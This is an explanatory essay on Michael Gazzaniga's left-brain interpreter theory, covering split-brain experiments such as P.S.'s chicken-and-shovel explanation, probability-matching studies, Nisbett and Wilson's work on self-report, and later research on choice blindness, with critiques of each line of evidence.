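# Gazzaniga's left-brain interpreter and the reliability of self-explanation

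## Split-brain patients who explained actions they had not chosen

The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga proposed that the left half of the human brain contains an interpreter, a mechanism that produces explanations for a person's actions, feelings and experiences whether or not it has any information about their real causes. He arrived at the idea in the 1970s with Joseph LeDoux, then his student, while they were studying people who had undergone surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres as a treatment for severe epilepsy. When an experimenter asked these patients why they had just done something, they sometimes quickly gave a sensible but wrong answer.

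Neurologists call such an answer a confabulation, a false or ungrounded account that a person gives sincerely. Gazzaniga went on to argue that everybody has an interpreter. If he is right, people's confident accounts of their own reasons are weaker evidence of those reasons than most people assume. Researchers have since raised a similar worry about language models, which also give fluent reasons for their answers. However, the original evidence comes from a handful of patients, and much of it from one teenage boy.

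### How to test one hemisphere at a time

The main link between the hemispheres is the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Callosotomy is surgery to cut it so that a seizure on one side of the brain cannot easily spread to the other. A split-brain patient is someone whose hemispheres have been disconnected this way. The hemispheres also have several smaller connections, but Gazzaniga writes in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that surgeons typically cut only the callosum.

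People look surprisingly normal after this operation, and reports from the 1940s held that it had no effect on the mind. In the *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga recalls that nobody expected much when he joined Roger Sperry's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology and was assigned to look for an effect. He tested the first patient, W.J., before surgery and found that he could name whatever appeared on either side of a screen. A month after the operation, W.J. could still describe things on the right but nothing on the left. When Gazzaniga let him point instead of speak, he responded to things on the left without difficulty.

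When a person stares at a dot, light from everything to the left of the dot falls on the right half of each retina, and the nerve fibres from both of those half-retinas lead to the right hemisphere. Whatever is to the right of the dot goes to the left hemisphere in the same way. Closing one eye makes no difference, because each eye sends fibres to both hemispheres. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum then carries the information across. After callosotomy, the information stays in the hemisphere where it arrived, provided that the patient's eyes do not move. Experimenters therefore show each picture too briefly for the patient to look towards it. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used a slide projector with an electronic shutter and exposures of 100 to 150 milliseconds.

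Control of the hands is crossed as well. Either hemisphere can move both upper arms, but each can direct the fingers of only the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere alone. When a picture appears on the left, a split-brain patient will therefore say that he saw nothing, and then point to a matching object with his left hand.

This situation is very useful for studying self-explanation because the experimenter can give a patient a reason to act and know that the half of the brain that controls speech never received it.

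### The chicken and the shovel

P.S. was right-handed. He had severe convulsions at about age two, with a focus in the left temporal lobe, and then developed normally until seizures returned at ten. In January 1976, surgeons cut his entire corpus callosum.

P.S.'s right hemisphere could read better than that of any other split-brain patient LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga had seen. It could not produce speech, but P.S. could spell out answers in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. The experimenter read out a question with words missing, such as "Who blank?", and flashed the missing words ("are you?") to the right hemisphere. P.S. spelled "Paul". When the flashed word was "job", in a question about what he would pick if he had the choice, he spelled "automobile race". Shortly afterwards somebody asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, and he said he guessed he would be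 a draftsman.

The test that made P.S. famous required no reading. Gazzaniga describes it in an essay excerpted by History News Network as *The brain privileges storytelling*. He and LeDoux flashed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and, at the same time, a snow scene to his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to the picture cards that best matched what he had seen. Both hemispheres could see all the cards, according to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*. P.S. correctly chose a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left.

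When asked, "Why did you do that?", P.S. answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

The right hand did choose the chicken because the left hemisphere had received the picture of the claw. But the left hand chose the shovel because of the snow, so the patient's explanation for the shovel is false.

Because P.S. could read with his right hemisphere, the experimenters could also flash written commands to it and ask him aloud about the result. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) report in *A little history goes a long way* that P.S. stood in response to the command "stand up" and, when the experimenter asked why, said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." After the command "laugh", he laughed and said it was because the experimenters were funny.

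These command trials are in one way better evidence than the chicken and the shovel. A shovel is a sensible thing to have around chickens, so P.S. might just have been pointing out how the two cards fit together. But "I needed to stretch" is a statement about his own body and motive. He may have been stiff after a long session, but he got out of the chair because of the command.

### From P.S. to everyone

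Gazzaniga extended his conclusion from P.S. to people with intact brains. P.S.'s left hemisphere had no information about the cause of the action, yet it immediately produced an explanation from what it did have (the chicken and the sight of the left hand on the shovel). So the left hemisphere must contain a mechanism dedicated to producing explanations, which works even when the relevant facts are missing. Cutting the callosum cannot have created this mechanism. The operation only removed the information that would normally have kept the explanations accurate, or at least hidden their errors. Intact brains must therefore have the mechanism too, and since much of what healthy people do also starts in processes they cannot report, it must fill gaps in their explanations as well.

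In its strongest form, the claim covers all of waking life. Gazzaniga wrote in 1998 that the interpretive mechanism is "always hard at work, seeking the meaning of events", and that it looks for order and reason even where there is none. In Big Think's *A Tale of Two Brains, Coherent and Unified*, he describes the interpreter as a powerful force, always seeking explanations for our behaviour. The History News Network essay goes further, describing a person as "a confederation of relatively independent agents" whose output the interpreter turns into a single personal story.

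LeDoux, Michel and Lau recall a more modest account from the same period. It drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find a mismatch between what they expect and what happens stressful, and act to reduce the stress. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not initiated, and giving a reason relieved the stress. If dissonance drives the explaining, people should do it mainly when their own behaviour surprises them, whereas an interpreter that is always at work should also produce explanations when nothing is out of place. P.S.'s answers fit both accounts, because each time an experimenter had just given him something odd to explain.

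Gazzaniga has told the story many times, and his dates do not always agree. *A Divided Mind*, which appeared in November 1977, reports the Scrabble answers but contains neither the chicken test nor any "why" question. *The Split Brain and the Integrated Mind*, by Gazzaniga and LeDoux, appeared the next year in the book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Gazzaniga's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his book *The Social Brain* to 1985. In the History News Network essay, he places the chicken test in 1976 and says that he had been running such tests for 25 years before he thought of asking why. The gap was actually about 15 years, since he dates his first work with human patients to 1961 in the 2011 interview, and *Whole-Brain Interpreter*, a profile of him, has W.J. coming to the laboratory in 1962. The interview repeats the figure of 25 years, which would put the discovery in 1986, after both books. He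 may have been counting the years to *The Social Brain*.

The slip does not undermine the finding, but it is a reason to be careful with the details of the retellings. One important difference is the wording of the question. In the essay it was "Why did you do that?", whereas in 1998 Gazzaniga wrote that he asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The essay's wording implies that P.S. did it and had a reason, which leaves him less room to say that he has no idea.

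### Was it just a guess?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that P.S. made a reasonable guess because somebody had asked him a question. He could see his left hand on the shovel and his right hand on the chicken. A stranger who was watching and didn't know about the snow scene might well have come up with the chicken shed too.

Split-brain patients do guess. In the 2011 interview, Gazzaniga describes testing another early patient, N.G., with coloured lights. When a green light appeared on the left, N.G. might guess "red" aloud. Her right hemisphere had received the green light and could process the spoken word, and the mismatch set off a little twitch. N.G. would then correct herself and try another colour. Gazzaniga calls this cueing, and other researchers call it cross-cueing. One hemisphere gets information from the other through the body, not through nerve fibres between them.

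Information may also cross inside the brain. Myers (1984), in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, argues that partial information about a picture, such as its category or context, can reach the left hemisphere through the brainstem. P.S.'s chicken answer does not look much like a case of this, though. If any hint of cold or winter had reached his left hemisphere, we would expect him to mention snow, which explains a snow shovel much better than chickens do. He did not, and his answer fits an ordinary guess based on the cards in front of him.

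Gazzaniga can reply that P.S. did not talk like someone guessing. The explanation came "quick as a flash", in Gazzaniga's words, and neither he nor LeDoux reports any hedging. Also, when an experimenter asks split-brain patients what appeared on the left, they say that they saw nothing. In the 1977 experiments, P.S. failed to name the flashed words on every right-hemisphere trial. So he did not simply need to have an answer for everything, even though he readily explained his actions. If he did guess but took his guess for knowledge, he was confabulating by the usual definition, and the guessing account then describes how the interpreter works.

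It is hard to tell whether P.S. took his explanation for knowledge. It would help to know how often patients said "I don't know" when asked why, and how sure they were of the reasons they gave. Gazzaniga's 1998 article, his 2011 interview and the history by LeDoux, Michel and Lau don't give these figures. LeDoux and colleagues write that the left hemisphere "routinely" came up with a story that made sense of the response. In the History News Network essay, Gazzaniga mentions dozens of repetitions on several patients. Neither description shows whether P.S. confabulated on nearly every trial or on a memorable minority of them.

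The guessing account also casts some doubt on the word "always". All of these explanations followed a question, so they are evidence only of what happens when someone asks for a reason. Gazzaniga bases the idea that the interpreter runs unprompted on other kinds of experiments, which studied guessing, memory and the perception of causes.

### Few patients, and an odd one

P.S. was unusual even among split-brain patients. LeDoux and colleagues warned in 1977 that his case shows "what can exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally". Gazzaniga later made a similar concession about his earliest work. His first three patients had some language in the right hemisphere, but by 1998 he had concluded that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language.

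This weakens the case for the interpreter less than it might seem, because the interpreter is supposed to be in the left hemisphere and P.S. was unusual mostly in his right. His right hemisphere's ability to read let the experimenters give it commands, but it does not explain why he then made up reasons for obeying them. The chicken test uses only pictures, so patients whose right hemispheres cannot read can also take it, and by Gazzaniga's account several have.

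A harder problem is that P.S.'s left hemisphere was not ordinary either. His early seizures started in its temporal lobe, which may well be why his right hemisphere took on so much language. Myers mentions the general worry that years of epilepsy could have changed these patients' brains before surgery. He answers that the patients he discusses had no significant damage apart from the cut and that their hemispheres had specialised normally before surgery, so they are probably representative. That may be true of some of them, but not of W.J., who had frontal damage in his right hemisphere from war wounds, according to the *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga*. Showing that intact brains work this way therefore requires evidence from people who have them.

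### One mind or two

The best-known dispute about split-brain patients is over whether the operation leaves one conscious mind or two. It overlaps with the topic of the interpreter at only one point.

*A Divided Mind* argued that the split-brain patient P.S. had two minds. Critics had said that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing things and setting goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga therefore had P.S. rate sixteen words from good to bad, flashing each word to one hemisphere at a time. He consistently gave more negative ratings when the words were shown to his right hemisphere. About a month later, they ran a similar test with words of personal importance to him, and the two hemispheres' ratings were identical for 12 of 16. The researchers took the disagreements, along with the hemispheres' different career plans, as signs that the right hemisphere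 had a consciousness of its own. They added that no other split-brain patient had yet provided such evidence.

Forty years later, Pinto, Neville, Otten and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite view in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, after extensive tests of two patients. The patients saw stimuli on either side of the fixation point and responded with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. They could report that something was there and indicate where and what it was well above chance, and the kind of response made little difference. They could not, however, compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. On the standard account, only the left hand should have been able to respond to stimuli on the left, and the patients should have been unable to describe them. According to Discover magazine, both patients also said they saw the whole visual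 field, felt in control of their whole body, and had noticed no change in their unity since surgery. Pinto concluded, in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), that the brain "is still able to produce only one conscious agent".

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga responded in the journal *Brain* the same year, and again with Steven Hillyard and Michael Miller in 2018. Their main objection was that a patient can look unified because of cross-cueing, in which each hemisphere picks up on what the other makes the body do. Something similar had misled Gazzaniga before, when he and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other. The patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But with "sky" and "scraper" he drew a sky over a scraper, not a tall building. The hemispheres had taken turns controlling the drawing hand,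 so the words were combined only on the paper.

Cross-cueing works best when there are few possible answers, as with N.G.'s coloured lights, because a twitch carries little information. That makes it a less convincing explanation for accurate reports of where something was. Another possibility is that the split was real at first and then faded, since Pinto's team tested the patients many years after surgery, according to *The Psychologist*. Brains do change after callosotomy. Gazzaniga's patient J.W., for example, began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation. A later collective review, *Split brain: what we know now and why this is important*, reported agreement that perception and attention break down broadly while the control of action apparently remains unified, but it left the disagreement about consciousness open.

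Most of this does not change the case for the interpreter. Even if P.S. had a single consciousness throughout, he still stood up because of a written command and said that he needed to stretch. Critics of divided consciousness do not deny that such things happen. Pinto, Edward de Haan and Victor Lamme argue for one conscious agent in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), but their summary, reproduced in Bownds (2017), lists confabulation after left-hand actions among the five hallmarks of the syndrome.

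The finding that some split-brain patients can say what appeared on their left bears on Gazzaniga's argument, which requires that the speaking half of the brain not know the real reason for an action. A patient like Pinto's might see the snow scene, point to the shovel and explain that shovels are for snow, which would not be a confabulation. P.S.'s ignorance is better documented, because in the 1977 question trials he could not name any of the words his right hemisphere had just used to answer.

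## Whether the left hemisphere looks for causes in everything

Gazzaniga also holds that the interpreter explains events in the world unprompted. The best-known evidence comes from a guessing game.

### Guessing where the next shape will appear

In the game, a shape appears at the top or bottom of a screen, and the player predicts where the next one will appear. The order is random, but one position comes up more often, say 75% of the time. The best strategy is to guess the more common position every time, which psychologists call maximising. Most adults instead guess each position about as often as it comes up, which is called frequency matching.

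The accuracy of matching depends on p, the probability of the likelier position. A player who matches guesses that position with probability p, and because the order is random, each guess is independent of the outcome. The guess and the outcome are therefore both the likelier position with probability p², and both the rarer one with probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.75, matching is correct 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for maximising. The difference, (1 − p)(2p − 1), is largest at p = 0.75.

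George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga tested two split-brain patients with a game of this kind in *The left hemisphere's role in hypothesis formation* (2000). According to the summary in *Brain activations associated with probability matching* (Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues, 2005), the patients' left hemispheres tended to match, while their right hemispheres maximised. The researchers concluded that the left hemisphere was looking for a pattern in the random sequence. Such a search would produce matching because someone who believes there is a rule will expect the rarer position to turn up now and then, and any rule that fits the sequence so far has to predict it about a quarter of the time.

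People with intact brains also match their guesses to how often each outcome occurs. In the 2005 study, 22 volunteers made 400 predictions each while the shape appeared at the top 70% of the time. Eighteen of them matched, guessing "top" on 69% of trials on average, and none of the 18 had switched to maximising (always guessing "top") by the last block of trials. Matching gives about 232 correct guesses, whereas maximising gives about 280. One of the four maximisers told the experimenter that he knew he would do best by always choosing the top.

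It is less clear that matching is a sign of an interpreter. The volunteers consistently said afterwards that they had been looking for a pattern, but if Gazzaniga is right, we should be cautious about people's accounts of why they acted. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (2017) attributes the behaviour mainly to trying out both options and being influenced by recent outcomes. A person could do both without any theory about the sequence. There is also some doubt about how many people really match. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022) distinguishes matching from over-matching, in which people choose the likelier option more often than it occurs but not always. Miller and colleagues counted anyone who chose the likelier option up to 84% of the time as a matcher, and four of their 18 were between 77% and 82%.

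Maximising does not show that the right hemisphere has better judgement either. The sequence has no pattern, so a brain that forms no hypotheses about it will do well at this game. Pigeons, rats and children under four also maximise, and Miller and colleagues had found in earlier work that adults do too when they have to do a demanding memory task at the same time.

### False memories and inferred causes

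Gazzaniga's second line of evidence comes from memory tests. In 1992, Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga showed split-brain patients a set of scenes with a common theme, and later tested each hemisphere's memory of them. The left hemisphere falsely recognised new scenes that fitted the theme, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. In a 2014 review, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, Marinsek, Turner, Gazzaniga and colleagues interpret this as the left hemisphere filling gaps to make a coherent story.

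Another set of experiments suggests that the left hemisphere's memory errors may have little to do with stories. *Right-Hemisphere Memory Superiority* describes six experiments on a single patient, whose right hemisphere was better than the left at rejecting new items that resembled ones he had seen. This held for lists of words from one category, but also for faces and abstract visual forms. It is hard to see how an abstract shape could complete a story. The left hemisphere may store the general type of a thing and lose the details, which would produce the same errors without any search for causes.

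Experiments on causal inference test the claim more directly. Gazzaniga and a colleague showed a pair of objects, such as a match and a wooden log, to one hemisphere at a time and asked the patient to point to what the objects would produce together. The choices included a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette. According to Marinsek and colleagues, only the left hemisphere could reliably pick the bonfire, even though both hemispheres had a large vocabulary.

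But people see some causes without having to work them out. When one ball rolls up to another and the second moves off at once, it looks as if the first pushed it. If there is a delay or a gap between them, the impression disappears. Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues, in *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain* (2005), tested two split-brain patients and a group of people with intact brains, and found that seeing a cause and inferring one depend on different processes. Only the patients' right hemispheres could tell causal collisions from non-causal ones, while the left hemisphere was better at working out a causal structure from evidence. So even if the left hemisphere does look for causes everywhere, it fails to detect some that people normally see directly.

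### An interpreter on the right

The guessing result also depended on what the patients were guessing about. Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005), in *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, had one split-brain patient predict which of two types of face would come next. They chose faces because this patient's right hemisphere preferentially processed them. This time the right hemisphere, not the left, matched its guesses to how often each type appeared.

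This result comes from one patient, but the original finding came from only two. The obvious interpretation is that whichever hemisphere is better at handling the material also looks for patterns in it. Paul Corballis, one of Roser's co-authors, had already made a similar argument in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter* (2003), which proposes a second interpreter, in the right hemisphere, for vision.

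If each hemisphere interprets the things it specialises in, the left hemisphere's special role in P.S.'s explanations may exist only because it is the half that talks. The right hemisphere could be making up reasons too, and nobody would hear them. It also becomes doubtful that one mechanism produces all of these results, because matching moved to the other hemisphere when the stimuli changed, whereas spoken explanations cannot move in a patient whose speech is all on the left.

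Scans of people with intact brains have not supported the original view. Miller and colleagues scanned their volunteers during the guessing game and during a simpler task, in which they reported where the last shape had appeared. The researchers expected predicting to produce extra activity in the left hemisphere, but the extra activity was mostly in the right. When they made the comparison task harder by asking for the position of the shape three trials back, the difference disappeared, so the right-hemisphere activity probably came from keeping the recent sequence in mind.

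That left no activity in either hemisphere to attribute to the interpreter. The researchers suggested that the interpreter might run all the time, so that subtracting one task's activity from the other's cancels it out. This is possible, but this kind of scan could never detect a mechanism that never switches off. They also considered that their few patients might differ from other people, and called the idea of a strictly left-hemisphere interpreter "questionable".

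### Explaining and checking

Marinsek and colleagues propose a revised theory in which the left hemisphere tends to reduce uncertainty by producing explanations, while the right tends to resolve inconsistency by rejecting explanations that conflict with the evidence.

Their most vivid example is an experiment by Deglin and Kinsbourne on patients having electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one hemisphere. The experimenters told patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, one patient said that it did, since every state has one. With the left suppressed, the same patient answered, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?" Overall, patients whose left hemispheres were working alone followed the logic even when it contradicted what they believed, and answered faster and more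 confidently than before treatment.

Studies of brain damage also fit the theory. In one, patients read two sentences that made sense together, but one was misleading by itself. Those with damage to the right hemisphere had trouble giving up their first idea and made more wrong inferences than other people, especially when the misleading sentence came first.

The review also reports substantial evidence against this view. Two studies used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the frontal cortex on one side before a reasoning task. According to the theory, disrupting the left side should make people rely more on their existing beliefs. Instead, it removed the influence of those beliefs, and disrupting the right side increased it. Split-brain patients also do not develop delusions, although the theory implies that they should be prone to them, because their left hemisphere is cut off from the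 right hemisphere that is supposed to check it. The review suggests that these patients have no strange experience that needs a delusion to explain it. But P.S. watched his own body stand up when his speaking hemisphere had no access to the reason, which seems strange enough. The review's other suggestion, that the left hemisphere can do some checking of its own, is more convincing.

If the revised theory is even roughly right, it weakens Gazzaniga's inference from split-brain patients to everyone else. It holds that the operation cuts the interpreter off from information and also from the processes that would normally reject a bad explanation. People with intact brains would still produce explanations readily, but they would discard more of the bad ones, so P.S. would be a poor guide to how often their explanations are wrong.

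### Investors and pundits

Writers on judgement have applied the idea of the interpreter well outside the laboratory. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, uses it in his books *More Than You Know* and *The Success Equation* to help explain why investors see skill in results that were largely due to luck. In *Pattern Recognition*, a report for Morgan Stanley's investors, Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) use it to explain why experienced analysts trust patterns that are not there.

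The report opens with Conagra, a food company that announced an acquisition in 1990. A senior Wall Street analyst downgraded its shares because most acquisitions fail to create value for the buyer and this one would reduce reported earnings. The shares rose about 4% that day while the market fell about 1%, though a single day's price is weak evidence that the analyst was wrong. The report then describes a module in the left hemisphere that creates narratives linking cause and effect, presents the guessing results, and states, "Your left hemisphere is inclined to see patterns where none exist." An endnote mentions that the result was reversed for faces.

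That endnote undermines the sentence in the main text but doesn't affect the investment advice, which never depended on which hemisphere was responsible. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend checking how often similar situations have turned out well in the past, and recording one's intuitions to see whether they come true. The evidence for doing so comes from behaviour. In one coin-tossing game with a coin that came up heads 60% of the time, nearly half the players bet on tails more than five times. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003, and found them little better than chance and usually worse than simple extrapolation. An investor who knows these results learns nothing more about the odds from the fact that two split-brain patients matched frequencies with their left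 hemispheres.

The split-brain work could help explain why the errors are hard to notice. P.S. was unaware that he had made up his explanation, and an analyst may be too. But the support for this comes from the chicken-and-shovel task, not the guessing game, where a player can guess "bottom" without being sure of anything. Both tasks are also quite different from what pundits do. A pundit who explains why shares fell yesterday knows the outcome and is looking for a cause. Pundits also usually have an audience and a professional reason to sound certain, so explaining why they rarely say they have no idea does not require a special brain mechanism.

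### When looking for patterns makes sense

Frequency matching is a mistake in the laboratory because the experimenter has made sure that there is no pattern, but elsewhere there often is one. Miller and colleagues point out that events are often caused by earlier events, so a drive to form hypotheses about them is useful. If a rule had determined where the shapes appeared, a player who found it would have been right every time, and would have guessed "top" exactly as often as the shape appeared there, while the maximisers would still have been right only 70% of the time.

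Odds can also change. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* cites a suggestion by the psychologist Charles Gallistel that matching is a built-in policy that helps in changing environments because it keeps an animal sampling all of its options. In some situations, matching is also close to the best strategy. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* describes one in which a reward, once assigned to an option, stays there until the animal collects it. The longer the animal has neglected an option, the more likely that option is to hold a reward.

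These defences do not fully excuse the volunteers in the guessing game. They saw where the shape appeared on every trial, whatever they had guessed, so they could have looked for a rule without lowering their score by guessing "top" every time and testing each idea in their heads before acting on it. They lost points because they acted on untested hunches, and most of them kept doing so for 400 trials.

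Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner make much the same distinction in *Superforecasting*. Their second chapter retells P.S.'s story, but they consider the urge to explain mostly good. They object to how quickly people go from "I have no idea" to certainty, without considering that their first explanation is only one of several possibilities. This is a better use of the split-brain evidence than Mauboussin's, because it doesn't depend on where in the brain the explanations come from.

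The jump to certainty does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected. Mauboussin and Callahan contrast chess, where causes are clear and feedback is fast and accurate, with fields such as economic forecasting, where they are not. A chess player who sees a false pattern is likely to lose the game and learn from it, but a forecaster who explains a recession wrongly may never find out and can reuse the explanation for the next one.

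## Whether people with intact brains know why they act

Gazzaniga's claim that everybody has an interpreter needs evidence from people whose hemispheres are still connected. The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* reported that when experimenters asked participants why they had behaved as they did, participants rarely mentioned the factor that the experiment had shown to matter.

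Nisbett and Wilson's thesis is about judging, choosing, solving problems and similar processes. People usually know the result, for example that they like somebody or prefer one coat to another, but they may have little or no direct access to the process itself. When asked for the cause, they work out what would plausibly make a person respond that way, using theories that they mostly share with the rest of their culture. These theories often give the correct answer, but Nisbett and Wilson argue that even then the answer does not come from introspection, which means learning about one's own mind by a route that outside observers do not have.

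This sounds a lot like the interpreter, but the two ideas apparently arose separately. Nisbett and Wilson cite no split-brain research, and the journal received their article in December 1976, eleven months before *A Divided Mind* came out. Both groups drew on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. But Nisbett and Wilson need no special mechanism in the left hemisphere, because on their account people explain themselves with the same knowledge they use to explain others. Healthy people could therefore make P.S.'s kind of mistake all the time without the interpreter Gazzaniga describes.

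### Stockings and detergent

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that position could have had an effect when the interviewer asked.

In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers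 used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. However, the number who said so for each target bore little relation to the estimated number whom the cues had influenced. For some targets nobody reported an influence, and for one the number who did was 244% of the estimate.

Neither result is as clear as the chicken and the shovel, because in that experiment the experimenters knew why the left hand had chosen as it did. Nisbett and Wilson knew only what had influenced the group. About half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the cue would have said it anyway, so a student who credited his mother may have been right. The shoppers may not have been entirely wrong either. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people might shop around, passing over the first items they see in favour of later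 ones. If the last pair seemed sheerer by the time a shopper reached it, her explanation was incomplete rather than made up. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that other factors may have mattered more than the ones they manipulated, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

They also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from the studies how often people are wrong in ordinary life. However, the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

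### What an outsider would have said

Nisbett and Wilson's most useful idea was to compare participants' explanations with those of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. Outsiders cannot look into a participant's mind, so if they name the same causes just as accurately, the participant's answer does not require introspection. Privileged access means knowing one's own mind better than an observer with the same outward evidence could. A self-report therefore shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than the observer's.

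Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file predicted how such factors would affect their own ratings. The researchers measured each factor's actual effect by comparing the ratings of women who had received that information with the ratings of those who had not.

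| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were close to worthless, and the outsiders did no better.

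Matching an outsider's explanation does not prove that a person lacks access to the real reason, since both will name that reason if it is also the obvious one. This objection works for the intelligence rating but not for the other three, where readers and outsiders made the same mistakes. If the readers had found their answers by looking inward, they probably would not have shared the outsiders' errors.

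The statistics are a bigger problem. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so one unusual factor can change it a lot, and averages can hide individuals who knew what had influenced them. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own mental processes.

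*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that demand characteristics, the cues that let participants guess what an experimenter expects, could explain Nisbett and Wilson's data. It also argues that the comparison with observers is confounded. Observers and participants may well agree because both are guessing what a sensible answer would be, even if the participants could have said more.

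### Choice blindness

Three decades later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues in Sweden found a way to catch people giving reasons for choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

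Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers named this effect choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and give reasons for the option they did not choose.

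Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the others in confidence, detail or emotion. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had lacked.

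Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that ordinary explanations are made up too, but they call it a radical reading, and their experiment supports it only weakly. An invented explanation can sound just like a true one. The swap also tests whether people remember which face they chose, and someone who has forgotten can do little but look for reasons in the picture in front of them. The experiment shows how easily people come up with reasons, as P.S. did, but not that they had no access to their real reasons a few seconds earlier.

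### Did they really miss the swap?

Some participants may have noticed and kept quiet. According to an article on the website of *The Psychologist*, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real and people had not simply been afraid to speak up. Later experiments make this less certain. In a computerised replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, close to the original figure. Only 12 of the 32 participants reported any swaps during the task, but another 12 did when the experimenters asked at the end whether there had been any problems.

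Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested directly whether people notice swaps without mentioning them. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps aloud. Once told about the trick, they could identify 115 of the 138 they had not mentioned. Their pupils had widened in response to swapped pictures whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, eight said that they had knowingly given reasons for the wrong picture. Confabulation has to be sincere, so these people were cooperating rather than confabulating.

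The result was much weaker with black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment. A second group of 23 people later identified only 20 of 68 unmentioned swaps, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. It is also easier to blame a computer for an error than to accuse an experimenter. Vogel's thesis at Lund University found that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it, which can't be explained by people noticing it and staying silent. So choice blindness is probably real, but it is less common than the 13% detection rate suggests and depends heavily on how memorable the options are.

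Whether people notice a swap may also depend on what they do before they see the swapped picture. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people and added a guided interview after one of each person's three swapped choices. While the picture stayed face down, the interviewer helped the participant relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as what the participant had looked at first and what had happened next, but never asked "why". Participants then turned the picture over. They detected 80% of the swaps after an interview (20 of 25) and 33% without one (16 of 48).

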